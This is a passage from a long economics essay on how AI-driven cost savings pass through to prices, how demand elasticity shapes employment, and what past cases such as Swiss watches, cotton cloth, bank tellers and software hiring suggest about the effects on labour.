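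Using data from 39 countries since the Second World War, Comin and colleagues estimate that income effects account for over 73% of the shifts in employment between sectors that their model predicts. Imas, citing the version published in 2021, gives the figure as over 75% and describes it as a share of the observed shifts, which is a stronger claim. The economist Timo Boppart used a different model of demand and found that prices and incomes mattered about equally. In both results, income effects are large enough for Imas's argument. Baumol's cost disease, the rise in the relative cost of work that machines cannot speed up, would push spending in the same direction.

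The argument is weakest where it moves from services in general to human services. The service sector that grew in the twentieth century included bookkeeping, insurance and call centres, and AI can do much of that work. People bought these services because they needed the work done, and only humans could do it. Comin and colleagues' estimates do not separate such work from work that customers value because a person does it.

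Imas has some evidence for the narrower category. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Prices in those categories also cover rent, ingredients and equipment, so the spending overstates the taste for human company. Imas estimates that nearly 50 million people in the United States work in the relational categories, but many of their customers would probably accept a machine for part of the service. The forecast also depends on households having the money. A household that earned its $100 by making the goods that are now cheap may not have $40 to spare, and Imas expects a harder time for developing countries whose economies depend on producing such goods for export.

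### What survived of three older trades

The Swiss watch industry is the favourite example of a craft that survived a cheaper substitute. A cheap quartz watch keeps better time than an expensive mechanical one, yet people still buy mechanical watches for their workmanship and prestige. According to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry, employment fell from around 90,000 in 1970 to just over 30,000 in 1984, before mechanical watches became popular again. Employment had recovered to 65,237 by 2023, according to *Watchmaking sees unprecedented hiring* (2024), from the Swiss government's SME Portal.

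That is about 72% of the old workforce, an impressive recovery for a technically obsolete product, but it took nearly 40 years. The figure also covers the whole industry, including quartz watches and office staff, so the mechanical craft employs fewer people. A year earlier, *Boom in watchmaking industry employment* (2023), on the Swiss government's SME Portal, described 60,823 employees as close to the pre-crisis level, although that number was a third lower.

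The collapse also had causes other than quartz. The historian Pierre-Yves Donzé, quoted by chmandaue in *Perceptions during the Swiss Crisis*, puts more weight on rivals' better production methods. One Japanese company made 14 million mechanical watches in 1970, before quartz watches spread. Europa Star, a watch trade magazine, describes how the Swiss left the cheap end of the market altogether and turned to luxury. Their recovery therefore came from selling a different product to richer customers.

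A recorded song can reach any number of listeners at almost no extra cost, while a concert needs the performer on stage every night. Imas, in *Someday we will all be artists*, gives the price of a Taylor Swift concert ticket as $6,500, though anyone can hear the same songs at home for next to nothing. Yet arts, entertainment and recreation together make up only 1.1% of American GDP, according to Trammell, and their wages come to less than 0.6%. Musicians receive only part of those wages, because the category also includes sport and gambling. The figures show that live performance is a small employer today, but they don't cover how many musicians worked before recording. Similarly, a theatre ticket often costs more than a cinema ticket, but people spend far more in total on films.

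The painted miniature, a portrait small enough to hold or wear in a locket, did much worse. Photography became public in 1839, and by the 1850s Parisian studios were making many thousands of portraits a year. Imas writes that many portrait painters lost their livelihoods. Painting as a whole flourished as the Impressionists and their successors did what a camera could not, and Imas believes more people now make a living as artists than ever before.

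But new painters such as Monet sold different pictures from the portrait painters, largely to different people, so painting could grow even while miniature painters lost work. Imas offers no count of portrait painters before and after the camera. The number of artists has grown since then, but in a much larger and richer population, so that growth is weak evidence of what happened to portrait painters.

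The people who remain in a luxury niche can do very well even when most of the trade has gone, so their success doesn't show that the trade has survived. Suppose clients accept the machine for 950 of the 1,000 monthly translations, and the clients for the other 50 insist on a human translator and will pay double.

| Measure | Before the machine | Human translations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per month | 1,000 | 50 |
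| Price per document | $80 | $160 |
| Total spending per month | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| Hours of work per month | 2,000 | 100 |
| Hourly pay | $40 | $80 |

A journalist who interviewed the remaining translators would find that their pay had doubled, but there would be work for only about 0.6 of a person, down from twelve. The 50 clients would have to pay $1,600 each to keep total spending at its old level. These figures leave out any work checking the other 950 documents, which is a different job.

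### Trammell's doubts about labour's share

Some economists hope that a taste for human work will keep up labour's share, the part of national income that goes to workers, even when machines can do everything else. Trammell explains why this is possible and then why he does not expect it. In one of his models, people's well-being is

*u* = *N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

*K* is the quantity of machine-made goods, *L* is the quantity of services that must come from a person, and *N* is the range of goods invented so far. For a given *N*, each additional unit of machine-made goods adds less well-being than the last, and the total well-being from them can never exceed *N*. Prices are proportional to the benefit of one more unit, so spending on machine-made goods is proportional to *K* × e^(−*K*/*N*) and spending on human services to *L* × e^(−*L*). Keeping *L* at 1 gives these results.

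| Case | *K* | *N* | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Ten times the goods, nothing new invented | 10 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Ten times the goods, ten times the range | 10 | 10 | 9% |

In the second case, people have so much of the same goods that they will pay almost nothing for more, and nearly all their money goes to other people. In the third, there are always new things to buy. Trammell thinks history looks like the third case. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost none of their income on singers, because they have since invented cars and smartphones. Advanced AI would speed up such invention.

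Trammell has other reasons for doubt. Natural beaches, historical artefacts, patents and flight paths for private jets will be scarce along with human work, and American mining alone already makes up a slightly larger share of GDP than arts, entertainment and recreation. Human services also take up the customer's time, so someone who could spend the evening on far better machine-made entertainment might decline a mediocre play even if the ticket were free. And rich people can compete for status by owning sports teams or space companies, which does not require employing many people. He concedes that the taste for human work may prove stronger than these reasons suggest, since people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, although the computers play better.

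Imas replies that labour's share of the whole economy may well fall, but that spending and jobs within rich economies will still shift towards the relational sector. He argues that the earlier decline of the artisans was only one stage. Most households were too poor to turn down a cheap machine-made chair, but they may choose differently once such chairs cost almost nothing. He also makes a stronger claim, that demand for human services will keep labour's share substantial. As evidence, he points to billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food.

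Trammell replied in the comments on Imas's essay that billionaires' spending shows only what rich people buy from today's range of goods. The spending of a medieval Englishman with 40 times the average income would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 a year spends money in 2026. Trammell has the better evidence on labour's share of income. Both economists cite Joachim Hubmer's study of the United States, which found that richer households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods. But labour's share fell over the period Hubmer studied even though the country grew richer, because new technology kept creating more uses for capital.

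## Judging whether the saving reaches the buyer

Suppose buyers accept the checked machine translation as equivalent to the human version. It costs $20.50 to supply instead of $80, a saving of $59.50 per document. Pass-through is the share of that saving that reaches the buyer as a lower price. It is 100% if the price falls by $59.50 and zero if the price stays at $80.

The theory comes from economists' work on how much of a tax sellers can add to their prices. *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013) extends the results for competitive markets to markets where sellers have some power over the price. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review written for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, covers most of what a reader needs.

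### Many sellers and one seller

If many agencies can supply any number of checked translations at $20.50 each, competition pulls the price down to that cost, as with Ricardo's cloth, and pass-through is 100%. Some real markets come close. British petrol retailers passed on nearly all of their cost changes, according to an Office of Fair Trading inquiry cited by the economics consultancy Oxera.

This result holds only when every seller shares the saving. If only one small agency gets the machine, it cannot handle enough documents to move the market price. It still charges $80 and keeps the saving, so pass-through is zero even in a perfectly competitive market.

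Now take a single seller. Let *a* be the most that any buyer would pay, and suppose that each further document sold per month lowers the price by a fixed amount *b*. Demand is then a straight line, *P* = *a* − *bQ*. If each document costs *c* to supply, the seller's profit is

(*P* − *c*) × *Q* = (*a* − *c*)*Q* − *bQ*²

One more document adds *a* − *c* − 2*bQ* to profit. The 2 is there because the seller has to lower the price on all the other documents too. Profit is highest where this addition reaches zero, at *Q* = (*a* − *c*)/2*b*, and putting that quantity back into the demand line gives

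*P* = (*a* + *c*)/2

Each dollar cut from the cost therefore lowers the price by 50 cents. If the most any buyer would pay is $200, the single seller charges $140 when a translation costs $80 to produce and $110.25 when it costs $20.50.

The standard model for cases between these extremes has *n* sellers who each choose how much to sell, given what the others sell. The price is (*a* + *nc*)/(*n* + 1). With the same $200 demand line, the results are as follows.

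| Number of sellers | Price before the machine | Price if every seller's cost falls | Price if only one seller's cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $140.00 | $110.25 | $110.25 |
| 2 | $120.00 | $80.33 | $100.17 |
| 4 | $104.00 | $56.40 | $92.10 |
| 9 | $92.00 | $38.45 | $86.05 |
| Very many | $80.00 | $20.50 | $80.00 |

The figure of one half for a monopolist depends on demand being a straight line. If buyers instead respond to every 1% fall in price by buying about 2% more, at any price, a monopolist makes the most profit by charging twice its cost. The price then falls from $160 to $41, which is twice the fall in cost, so pass-through is 200%. Buyers still pay double what the translation costs, so a high pass-through rate doesn't mean they are getting a good price. RBB Economics found little research that measured the shape of demand in practice, so nobody can safely assume one half,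 or any other figure, for a particular market.

### What keeps the price up, and who gets the money

A firm with the only translation machine would like to charge $110.25, but translators working by hand will still do the job for $80, at least while they can earn $40 an hour elsewhere. The firm only has to undercut them, so it charges a little under $80 and buyers gain almost nothing.

The same reasoning applies when the machine's owner sells to agencies rather than to the final client. Competing agencies would pay up to $60 for a draft that costs the owner $0.50 to produce, since a draft plus $20 of checking would then cost them the same $80. A second supplier with an equally good machine would push the $60 down towards $0.50. A patent keeps that supplier out until the patent expires, and data can too if rivals lack the texts to train a comparable system. Who gains from data depends on who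 holds it, and an agency with ten years of a client's approved translations may be better placed than the AI company. Pass-through rates also multiply along the chain. If the AI company passes on half of a fall in its costs and the agency passes on half of what it receives, the client gets a quarter of the original fall.

Limited computing capacity works differently. Suppose there are several machine owners but only enough computers for 200 of the 1,000 monthly documents. People must translate the other 800, and they will not do it for less than $80. Nobody with a machine has any reason to charge less, because the most expensive document that buyers still need sets the price for all of them. More generally, pass-through in a competitive market is

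1 / (1 + *elasticity of demand* / *elasticity of supply*)

where the elasticity of supply is the percentage rise in output that a 1% higher price brings out. When both elasticities are 1, half of a cost saving reaches buyers. When output cannot grow at all, none does.

Sometimes the agency keeps some or all of the saving. An agency with a trusted name can charge $50, as in the earlier example, and split the gain with its clients. An agency whose clients can't read Japanese may be able to keep charging $80, because they can't judge the translation and may take a price of $20.50 as a sign of bad work.

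How the agency bills also affects whether the saving reaches the client. Arduini (2026), in *Focal pricing constraints and pass through of input cost changes*, finds that pass-through depends partly on frictions in setting prices, and a fee agreed in advance is one such friction. If the agency charges a fixed $80 per document, or charges for a result, it keeps the whole saving until the client renegotiates or asks for other bids. If it charges $40 an hour, the bill drops from $80 to $20.50 at once. The agency then loses about three quarters of its revenue on the job, which gives it a strong incentive to avoid the machine or raise its rate. At $159 an hour, half an hour of checking and a $0.50 draft would bring the bill back to $80.

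| Situation | Price | Buyer gains | Agency gains | Machine's owner gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition at every stage | $20.50 | $59.50 | $0 | $0 |
| One supplier of the machine, through a patent or data | $80 | $0 | $0 | $59.50 |
| Too few computers for all the documents | $80 | $0 | $0 | $59.50 |
| Trusted agency | $50 | $30 | $29.50 | $0 |
| Buyers cannot judge quality | $80 | $0 | $59.50 | $0 |
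| Fixed fee, not yet renegotiated | $80 | $0 | $59.50 | $0 |
| Hourly billing at the old rate | $20.50 | $59.50 | $0 | $0 |
| Hourly billing at double the rate | $40.50 | $39.50 | $20 | $0 |

The agency's gain need not reach its staff, which depends partly on the employer's power over wages.

The full cost is $20.50 in every row. A forecaster who predicts that the price will fall to that cost has assumed competition without checking for it, which is probably the most common mistake in predictions about AI and prices. People also make the opposite mistake of concluding that the machine saves nothing because a firm still charges $80, when the firm may be saving $59.50 and keeping it.

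### When the buyer stops buying

A client can also bypass the agency if someone on its staff reads both languages. It can buy the $0.50 draft directly and have that person check it. This limits what even a very powerful agency can charge, since few clients will pay much more than it would cost to do the work themselves.

*The collapse of web coding gigs is getting ugly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 53% of small business owners now use AI to create their own websites, and that AI website builders saved them $850 on average. The savings figure comes from a survey by a vendor, apparently the web-hosting company Bluehost, which has an interest in owners believing it. It is also unclear whether the $850 accounts for the owner's time. If it doesn't, ten hours of work at $40 an hour would reduce the saving to $450, and 25 hours would turn it into a $150 loss.

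Owners seem to have worries other than money. In Bluehost's *2026 Market Study*, a survey of 350 small American businesses, 32% named accuracy and quality as their top concern about AI, 29% named losing the human touch, and 5% named cost. Some of these owners would presumably still pay a designer for accuracy, quality or a human touch.

The gain from a home-made website goes to the owner and to whoever sells the tool. Web designers get none of it, but some of the companies that host their clients' sites do, because they sell these tools. The trade site webhosting.today (2026) describes an AI builder for WordPress sites from the hosting company DreamHost, and similar tools from Wix and Squarespace, which keep customers on their own platforms.

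Average prices can be misleading when buyers start doing the work themselves. Suppose designers sell eight simple websites at $850 each and two complicated ones at $5,000 each, for an average of $1,680. If the owners of the simple sites start building their own, the average price of a professionally made website rises to $5,000, even though no designer has raised a price and most of the buyers have left.

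### Light and nails

Over long periods, buyers have received enormous savings from cheaper production, though ordinary price records may not show them. *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality* (Nordhaus, 1996) traces the price of light back to Babylonian times. People bought candles, oil, gas or electricity rather than light itself, so the economist William Nordhaus measured how much light each source gave and calculated the price of 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what a candle gives off in 77 hours. Producing that much light with a wood fire took about 60 hours of gathering and chopping wood, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*.

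From 1800 to 1992, the price of light fell by a factor of about 3,400 relative to consumer prices in general. *Seven centuries of energy services* puts the cost of light in the United Kingdom in 2000 at less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 level. Conventional price indexes captured almost none of this fall. Nordhaus found that they overstated the growth in the price of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

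A price index can miss a fall in the price of light if it follows the price of what people buy to get light, such as electricity. HumanProgress' *lighting costs near nothing now* reports from Nordhaus's figures that an electric bulb gave 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 and a compact fluorescent gave 68 in 1992. If the price of electricity had stayed the same, an index of electricity prices would have shown no change while light became 26 times cheaper.

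Nails are a less spectacular example but perhaps a more useful one, because they have changed so little. Sichel (2021), in *The Price of Nails since 1695*, found that their real price fell about tenfold between the late 1700s and the middle of the twentieth century, with a decline of 1.6% a year from 1792 to 1930. Nails were once so expensive that people burned down abandoned buildings to recover them. The unit matters here too. When wire nails replaced cut nails around 1890, they cost more per pound but less per nail, because a pound held about 150 wire nails instead of 85 cut nails.

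A blacksmith needed about a minute to forge a nail. A modern worker can run seven machines that each make about 500 a minute, so output per minute of labour has risen about 3,500-fold, but the price fell only tenfold. Labour was about a third of the cost of nails in 1790, by Sichel's rough estimate, and iron was slightly more. Removing all the labour and changing nothing else would therefore have cut the cost by only about a third. The rest of the fall came from making better use of all the inputs together and, to a lesser extent, from cheaper materials. Since the mid-twentieth century the real price has risen, partly because materials became more expensive and American makers turned to specialty nails.

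We can't tell from Sichel's figures what share of each saving reached buyers. The calculation assumes perfect competition and attributes to productivity any price change that input prices don't explain, so a shrinking profit margin would look like better technology. The figures do show that much of the saving reached buyers over more than a century.

### Lawyers' and auditors' fees

Clients want a finished contract, but the published prices are mostly for hours of a lawyer's time. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds* (2025) reports on a Citigroup survey of more than 200 law firms, whose rates rose 9.6% in the first nine months of 2025 while demand for their work rose 1.9%. With rates up that much, a contract costs the client less only if the hours spent on it fall by more than about 9%. The hours for some contracts may have fallen that far, but the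 survey does not measure this.

Two officials at Norton Rose Fulbright, a large international law firm, told Bloomberg Government that any time AI saves benefits the client because the firm bills by the hour (*AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*). That is true if the hourly rate stays the same. But according to the same article, Wells Fargo put the previous year's rise in large firms' rates at more than 10%, and it is unclear whether any clients are seeing smaller bills.

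The largest clients evidently don't think their bills have fallen enough. *Couples counseling at Legalweek 2026* (Engelland, 2026) reports that law firms at a legal technology conference in March 2026 faced demands to prove that AI brought measurable savings. By September, Wall Street banks were changing how they buy legal work. Morgan Stanley is moving much of its outside legal work to competitive bidding and alternatives to the usual fees (LawFuel, *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings*, 2026). Goldman Sachs has asked firms how much time AI saves them and expects a share of the savings (HRD, *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay*). Citigroup now asks bidders to explain their AI savings. Its global head of legal, Adam Meshel, told the Financial Times that the bank expects costs to fall "significantly per transaction" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *And it begins…(a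 good start…)*, 2026).

Meshel is using the right unit, and bidding is the right remedy if firms have been keeping the savings. But the banks have not yet received the price cut they want. The evidence so far is consistent with large law firms passing on little of the savings from AI, but also with AI not having saved many hours. LawFuel cites LexisNexis research in which 94% of lawyers use AI for legal work, but that figure doesn't measure how much time they save.

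*Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes two reports from October 2026 that further complicate the question. Clio says AI is raising law firms' billable hours, while Everlaw says companies' own legal departments are using AI to send less work to outside firms. Both companies sell legal software and benefit from their own findings. Both claims could be true, since a firm can bill more hours on the work it keeps while its clients do the rest themselves, as the website owners did.

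At first, AI companies got very little of whatever law firms saved. Law firms in a Citigroup survey spent 0.11% of their revenue on generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Here Is How Big Law Is Preparing to Pay for the AI*, or $1.1 million for a firm with $1 billion in revenue. One firm's head of innovation expected the costs to rise in 2026 and 2027.

The clearest documented price cut is for an audit. KPMG International, the umbrella organisation of the accounting network, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton, to pass on savings from AI. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reports that the fee fell 14%, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025. KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton now knew them well, so AI may account for only part of the cut. Few clients know as much as KPMG about what an audit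 should cost, and a company that had never carried one out would have found it harder to challenge the fee.

Other clients may not have done as well as KPMG. *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value*, from FERF, a research foundation for finance executives, draws on 95 survey responses collected up to January 2026. But its comparison of fees at about 470 large American companies uses figures for the 2024 financial year, which is too early to show whether others won a similar cut.

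### Cheaper software and cheaper copies

Software is different because AI mostly lowers the cost of writing a program, which the company pays once. Supplying one more customer already cost almost nothing. A fall in the one-off cost gives an existing seller no reason to change its price, because the most profitable price depends on the cost of supplying one more customer. RBB Economics makes the same point about competitive markets, where fixed costs affect prices only if they change the number of active firms.

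That exception could be large. If AI can write a working copy of a commercial program, a rival no longer needs years of development to enter the market. Suppose a program costs nothing to supply to one more customer, and the keenest buyer would pay $100 for it. With straight-line demand, a single seller charges $50. Under the formula for several sellers, the price falls to $33 with one equally good copy on the market and $10 with eight, even if the original company's costs stay the same.

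A copy of a program may not compete on equal terms with the original, even if the two look the same. A business may pay for the original because it opens the business's old files reliably and comes with telephone support if a file won't open. The original company may also be able to get a court to stop a copy that infringes its copyright. A buyer who would have paid $50 might then still pay $45, even though an AI system could write the whole program for a few hundred dollars.

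## Estimating how much more will be bought

At $80 a translation, clients leave many documents untranslated that they would pay $20.50 to have translated. How much more they buy when competition lowers the price depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. A 1% price cut brings in 0.5% more orders if the elasticity is 0.5, and 2% more if it is 2.

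Over a large fall in price these percentages compound. If the elasticity, written *ε*, stays the same all the way down, the new quantity is

*Q*₁ = *Q*₀ × (*P*₀/*P*₁)^*ε*

where *Q*₀ and *P*₀ are the old quantity and price, and *P*₁ is the new price. Spending changes by a factor of (*P*₀/*P*₁)^(*ε* − 1). It rises if the elasticity is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays the same at exactly 1.

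Hours of human work follow a slightly different rule, because each document now needs fewer of them. If the time per document goes from *h*₀ to *h*₁, total hours change by a factor of

(*h*₁/*h*₀) × (*P*₀/*P*₁)^*ε*

In the translation example, the time per document falls to a quarter and the price falls by a factor of about 3.9.

| Elasticity | Documents per month | Spending per month | Hours of human work per month |
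|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 1,000 | $80,000 | 2,000 |
| 0 | 1,000 | $20,500 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 1,975 | $40,500 | 988 |
| 1 | 3,902 | $80,000 | 1,951 |
| 1.5 | 7,709 | $158,000 | 3,854 |

With an elasticity of 1, clients still spend $80,000, but $1,951 of it now pays for the machine's drafts. At $40 an hour, that money would have paid for the 49 hours of work that are lost. Hours return to 2,000 only at an elasticity of about 1.02.

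That threshold applies only if the whole saving reaches buyers. If a trusted agency charges $50 for the checked translation, it attracts fewer new orders than it would by passing on the whole saving, and hours recover only if the elasticity reaches about 2.95. If the price stays at $80, clients have no reason to buy more, and hours drop to 500 whatever the elasticity.

The threshold also assumes that somebody still checks each document. Suppose the machine becomes good enough that nobody needs to, and the price falls to $0.50. With an elasticity of 1.5, clients would order about two million documents a month, but none of those documents would require human work. The hours of human work would be zero at any other elasticity too.

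### The optimists' case

The best-known argument that efficiency increases the use of a resource is about coal. In the 1860s some people hoped that more efficient steam engines and furnaces would make Britain's coal last longer. Jevons, in *The Coal Question*, called this hope "wholly a confusion of ideas". Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they burned per ton of iron to less than a third of the earlier amount, and their total coal use then grew tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

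Economists now call this the Jevons paradox, although it seems paradoxical only if we ignore how demand responds to price. A better furnace makes iron cheaper, and if buyers respond strongly enough, making the extra iron uses more coal than the furnace saves. Not everyone believed that coal use would follow this pattern for long. John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014), the introduction to a journal's reprint of the chapter.

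Optimists about AI apply the argument about coal to skilled labour. Willison (2024) described the possibility that if code gets much cheaper to write, many more companies will want custom programs and will hire more engineers to provide them. The full argument holds only if AI cuts the hours each output takes, competition turns that saving into a lower price, many buyers were waiting for that price, and people still do part of the work.

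The economist James Bessen points out that power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew. (The hand-loom weavers fared much worse.) When a yard takes only 2% of the labour it used to, employment rises only if people buy more than 50 times as much cloth. They did, because cloth had been expensive and most people owned very little of it.

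The comparison with AI may also fail here. Fortune (2026) notes that steam power made new kinds of production possible, and asks whether cheaper legal memos and consulting presentations will do the same or whether clients already had most of the memos they wanted. Its counterexample is accounting software, which eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the wider accounting industry grew.

### Cotton cloth, steel and cars

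Bessen has made the most careful attempt to say when the optimists are right. The model in Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, starts with *L* workers who each make *A* yards of cloth, so that output is *A* × *L*. Competition keeps the price at the labour cost of a yard, which is the wage divided by *A*. Now suppose *A* rises by 1%. The price falls by 1%, so buyers want *ε*% more cloth, but each yard takes 1% less labour. Employment therefore changes by

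*ε* − 1 per cent

The number of jobs grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. (In the translation example the threshold is 1.02, because part of the new price pays for the machine.) Faster technical progress therefore creates jobs faster when demand is elastic, so it isn't necessarily worse for workers.

Bessen then estimated demand for three American industries over long periods, and found that the elasticity had collapsed in all of them.

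| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Employment in each industry rose for decades and then fell, even though productivity improved throughout. In cotton, output per hour grew nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while Americans' consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. Cotton and synthetic weaving employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. In steel, the number fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000 over the same period. Imports explain some of the later losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

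Bessen explains the pattern with the French engineer Jules Dupuit's 1844 observation that people put the same good to uses of very different value. A family will pay a lot for its first set of clothes but buys cloth for curtains only when cloth is cheap. When the price is high, most people cannot afford most of the uses they would like, so each price cut leads to many new purchases. Once everyone has clothes and curtains, a further cut adds almost none, as with Marshall's tea-drinker.

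The model's statistical fit is at least 98% in each industry, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Consumption, prices and incomes all moved steadily in one direction for a century or more, and a flexible curve will usually fit such data well. The elasticities in the table, including the 6.77, were calculated from the fitted curves rather than observed directly. The rise and fall in employment is much more certain than any single elasticity, because it appears in the job counts.

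For AI, the harder question is how much demand is still unmet when a task starts to be automated. Bessen warns that AI will not necessarily arrive in markets with as much unmet demand as there was for cloth in 1810. If people already buy about as much of something as they can use, employment in making it may fall without rising first.

Bessen also assumed that machines would take over only part of each job, which was reasonable given the past. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. But he says that demand no longer affects employment in an occupation once machines replace people completely, and he limits his forecast to the following 10 or 20 years, nearly nine of which have passed.

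### The bank tellers

Optimists have used bank tellers as an example for over a decade, and Vanguard's chief economist did so again in Fortune (2026) this August. Automated teller machines (ATMs) hand out cash and take deposits, which used to be most of a teller's work. According to Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015), the average urban branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them to compete for customers, increasing the number of urban branches by 43%.

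Multiplying the two changes gives 0.65 × 1.43, or about 0.93, so by these figures urban branches employed about 7% fewer tellers at the end than at the start. That is a small loss for a job whose main tasks a machine had taken over. Banks might have opened more branches even if branches hadn't become cheaper, because American states and then Congress lifted many restrictions on branching in the 1980s and 1990s.

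Accounts of bank tellers usually stop around 2010. The Richmond Fed reports that the number of bank branches peaked then at more than 90,000 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline in tellers since 2010 at nearly 30%, and the University of Michigan's Ford School cites a 15% drop between 2022 and 2023 alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 339,200 tellers in 2025 and expects that number to fall another 13% by 2035.

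Customers no longer needed the branch. The Bureau blames online banking, such as depositing a cheque by photographing it with a phone. The ATM had made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Phones then let customers bank without visiting a branch, so demand for branches fell at every price. An elasticity estimated from the ATM years would not have predicted this. Demand for translators could fall in the same way if clients' customers start reading foreign websites through a free translation tool in their browser. The client would then have no reason to order a translation, even at $0.50.

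### Demand for software and programmers

Software ought to be the optimists' best case today, because AI has made code much cheaper to write and almost every company can name a program it would like to have. Developers have written more code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar ones who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to a program) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

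The gains in finished releases were far smaller, because people still had to review and launch the work. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Releases on the Apple App Store also rose, by 60% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store*, which advises some caution about the underlying data.

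Some of the new software also replaces software that companies used to buy. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in which 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the software with coding agents instead. The respondents did not say how much money was involved. Purchased software's share of American investment has meanwhile grown, so any loss to vendors is not yet visible in the totals.

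People disagree about what the evidence on programmers' jobs shows. On the optimistic side, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-advertising site, reports that American postings for software developers rose almost 15% between February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code, and mid-2026, while postings overall fell 7%. The pay-data company Pave found that the same set of companies hired 9% more software engineers in 2025 than in 2024 (*Artificial Intelligence Isn't Killing the Software Engineer (Yet)*).

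*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) gives a reason to expect this to last. Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that works for its users. AI reduces the work of building, but they think better models alone will not remove the other two parts. They also looked into well-known layoffs that companies had blamed on AI and found other causes each time, such as over-hiring in the pandemic or pressure from an investor. New York State asks companies to say whether automation contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only one had said yes, for 46 workers out of about 25,000.

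But layoffs are the wrong measure, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say, because companies mostly adjust by hiring fewer people. The best evidence on hiring is Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which studied 5,414 large companies that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, from January 2023. Companies that bought Copilot were already growing differently from those that didn't, so the paper compared companies by when their contracts with GitHub came up for review. The review dates were set before Copilot existed, and companies found it easier to add a new product at a review. A year after their review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than those still waiting for theirs, and they were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers.

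If Copilot caused the whole difference, it cut quarterly technical hiring by about 29% at the companies that adopted it because of the review. The margin of error runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The drop was largest for junior software engineers, at roughly 40%. Hiring of accountants at the same companies did not fall, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation. Departures did not increase, and the total number of technical staff did not detectably change, because a year's hiring is small next to the existing workforce.

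Raymond and Dillon use a formula close to Bessen's. The percentage change in labour for a group of workers is the change in total software work, plus the change in the group's share of it, minus the change in productivity. Of these, they could observe only the change in labour. Their result suggests that in the first year, new projects did not create enough work to make up for the time saved, or that managers expected they wouldn't. The data end in June 2025, before most companies had agents that could build a whole feature, so current tools could have a larger effect in either direction.

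Other figures also weaken the optimists' case. Developer postings on Indeed are still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, and senior roles account for 71% of the recent increase. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that engineering openings at technology companies grew 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but only 2.5% in the past year. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, compared with 239,000 at the 2022 peak. Rachitsky thinks openings have risen while hiring has fallen because good engineers are getting harder to find. Companies may also be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

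Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, as interest rates rose and ten months before companies could buy Copilot, so the fall is not mainly evidence about AI. Even at companies in Raymond and Dillon's sample that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% of staff to 1.8%.

None of these sources measures the price of software, so we can't calculate an elasticity from them. But the number of programmers has stayed about the same. If they now get more done per hour, the amount of software work must have grown about as fast as their productivity, as it would with an elasticity near 1. I would not rely on this too heavily, because companies are slow to shrink a workforce and the decline in junior hiring could take several years to show up in the total. Still, the steady headcount is evidence against both a collapse in programming work so far and a boom like the one in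 cotton.

### Estimating the elasticity for a new task

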